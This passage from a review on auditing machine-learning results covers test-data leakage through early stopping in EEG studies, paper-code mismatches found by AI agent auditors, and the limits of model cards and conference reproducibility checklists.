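The second step can produce false alarms. In *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark for finding conflicts between papers and code, a default that differs from the paper's value does not count as a conflict if users can select that value through a configuration file or a command. The auditor therefore needs evidence of what the researchers ran. In one case from Wang and colleagues, the paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001, while the training scripts and 171 saved run files all have 0.001. These files are much stronger evidence than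 a mismatched default, although they do not show how much the different rate would change the accuracy.

Clean code isn't enough to show how a score was produced either. *Position* (2026), which argues for making results easier to verify, notes that public code sometimes omits steps behind the published scores, such as averaging several models.

### Interpreting the reruns

An auditor who reruns the training should first reproduce the published score with the published stopping rule. If that fails, some setting or processing step is missing, and the auditor can't attribute a difference in scores to early stopping.

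The auditor then holds a few people out of training for validation and applies the published stopping rule and both alternatives to the same saved checkpoints, as in the earlier design for comparing rules.

The table applies when the published rule relied on monitoring the test person's data. "Close" and "lower" mean close to or lower than the score that rule gives on the same checkpoints.

| Last checkpoint | Chosen by other people | Likely meaning |
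|---|---|---|
| Close | Close | The stopping rule hardly matters, and the score stands |
| Lower | Close | Long training does harm, but other people's data can prevent it, so the score stands |
| Close | Lower | The validation people are a poor guide, perhaps because there are too few |
| Lower | Lower | The score probably depended on the test person's labels |

The last row needs a second check with more people in the validation group, because training for too long and a poor validation group could together produce the same pattern. A gap from the last checkpoint's score is not enough evidence by itself. In older results that Suo and colleagues kept on record, the best test score on an emotion dataset was 10.36 points above the final-epoch score, and they warn that this gap alone does not measure leakage.

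An audit may uncover a large effect, as in the disease tasks described earlier, or a tiny one. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), using test data to decide when to stop training raised AUC by an average of 0.008 across 2,047 datasets.

### How often papers and code disagree

Wang and colleagues also had AI agents compare the 36 papers, all from the ICML 2026 conference, with their code. The agents recorded 238 contradictions, including 41 about hyperparameters in 26 papers and 22 about the training procedure in 16 papers. A mismatch counted as a contradiction only when the code's behaviour conflicted with an explicit statement in the paper.

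Agents produced the counts by reading code and did not retrain models to see whether the scores would change. The audit also started from the statements in each paper, so it was poorly suited to finding choices that authors had left out. It recorded only 11 such omissions, which is weak evidence of how common they are.

### Model cards and checklists

Existing reporting forms cover much of the minimum record, but most have no explicit question about who decided the stopping point. Kinahan and colleagues designed the EEG ML Model Card, a short summary to accompany a released model. It has sections for the experimental protocol, preprocessing, hyperparameter tuning, and code and data sharing.

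According to their filled-in example, the learning rate, batch size and dropout rate were tuned to balance "performance and generalizability". The example leaves out whose data guided the tuning and when training stopped. It already includes a statement that channel selection used only training data, so a similar line about stopping would fit easily.

Authors can also complete a conference checklist without reporting when they stopped training. One checklist question, reproduced in *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), covers data splits, hyperparameters, "how they were chosen" and the optimiser. The authors answered yes and listed splits by person, selection criteria and optimiser settings, but no stopping rule. The simple classifiers in their study may not have needed one, but authors whose models did could also answer yes without reporting it.

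The checklist for EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, has an item on whether a result is from a single run, a mean or a maximum. But an author who reports the best test epoch of one run could truthfully answer "single run" without disclosing how they chose the epoch.

REFORMS is a general checklist for research that uses machine learning. As Kinahan and colleagues describe it, authors should document all aspects of the design and performance. That includes the stopping rule, but authors can easily meet such a broad request without saying whose scores they used to decide when to stop training.

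Suo and colleagues propose a record for checkpoint comparisons that does address the problem. It lists the candidate epochs, the selection metric, the rule for ties and any use of labels from the test data. It also gives the score of a fixed checkpoint on the same trials, so readers already have the result of one of the audit's reruns. Other forms could cover most of what they miss by asking, "Whose data were used to decide when to stop training, and were any of those people also in the test set?"

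### Whether checklists change anything

Critics object that authors can complete a reporting checklist without changing their work. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution", and that someone who invented results could complete REFORMS just as easily.

There is some evidence of careless answers. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed the published EMNLP 2025 checklists. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for answering "no" were empty or had at most ten words. About 6% of checklists contained contradictions. Word count is a crude measure, since a short explanation can be adequate. The questions about experiments had the best explanations.

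At NeurIPS 2019, authors said they had provided code for about 40% of submissions, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those submissions. Some reviewers may have missed the code. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful.

It is also unclear whether checklists improve reporting. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the share of NeurIPS papers with open code rose by about 5 percentage points a year both before and after NeurIPS introduced its checklist. The comparison has no control group, and authors may choose a conference partly based on its requirements. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) notes that most research on checklists measures reporting quality, not whether anyone can reproduce the results.

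Other people can check released configurations and logs, which they can't do with a ticked box on a checklist. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit at STAI-X 2026 in which authors listed the command, expected output and known limitations for each table and figure. AI agents then compared these statements with the code, and human reviewers approved every request for changes. Papers with unresolved problems could not appear in the proceedings.

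The audit covered 133 results in 36 papers and raised 20 problems in ten of the papers, including missing code and differences between code and paper. Authors responded with corrections or explanations, and reviewers closed all 20 problems, although some results remained only partly verified. Three of the 48 results whose code ran still needed a correction or explanation, so code that runs may not match the paper.

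The authors' statements also made the agents less likely to request action. In repeated audits of the ten papers with problems, the agents requested action for 58.1% of results when they had the completed checklists and 71.8% when they had blank ones. The statements may have cleared up misunderstandings, or the agents may have trusted them too readily.

Even complete logs cover only the runs that researchers chose to keep. Suo and colleagues say their own audit program can check the files it receives but can't detect actions that nobody recorded. A researcher who tried 50 settings and released the log of only one would pass the audit. Publicly registering the list of settings before the first test makes it harder to leave out runs unnoticed, because an auditor can then look for every planned run.
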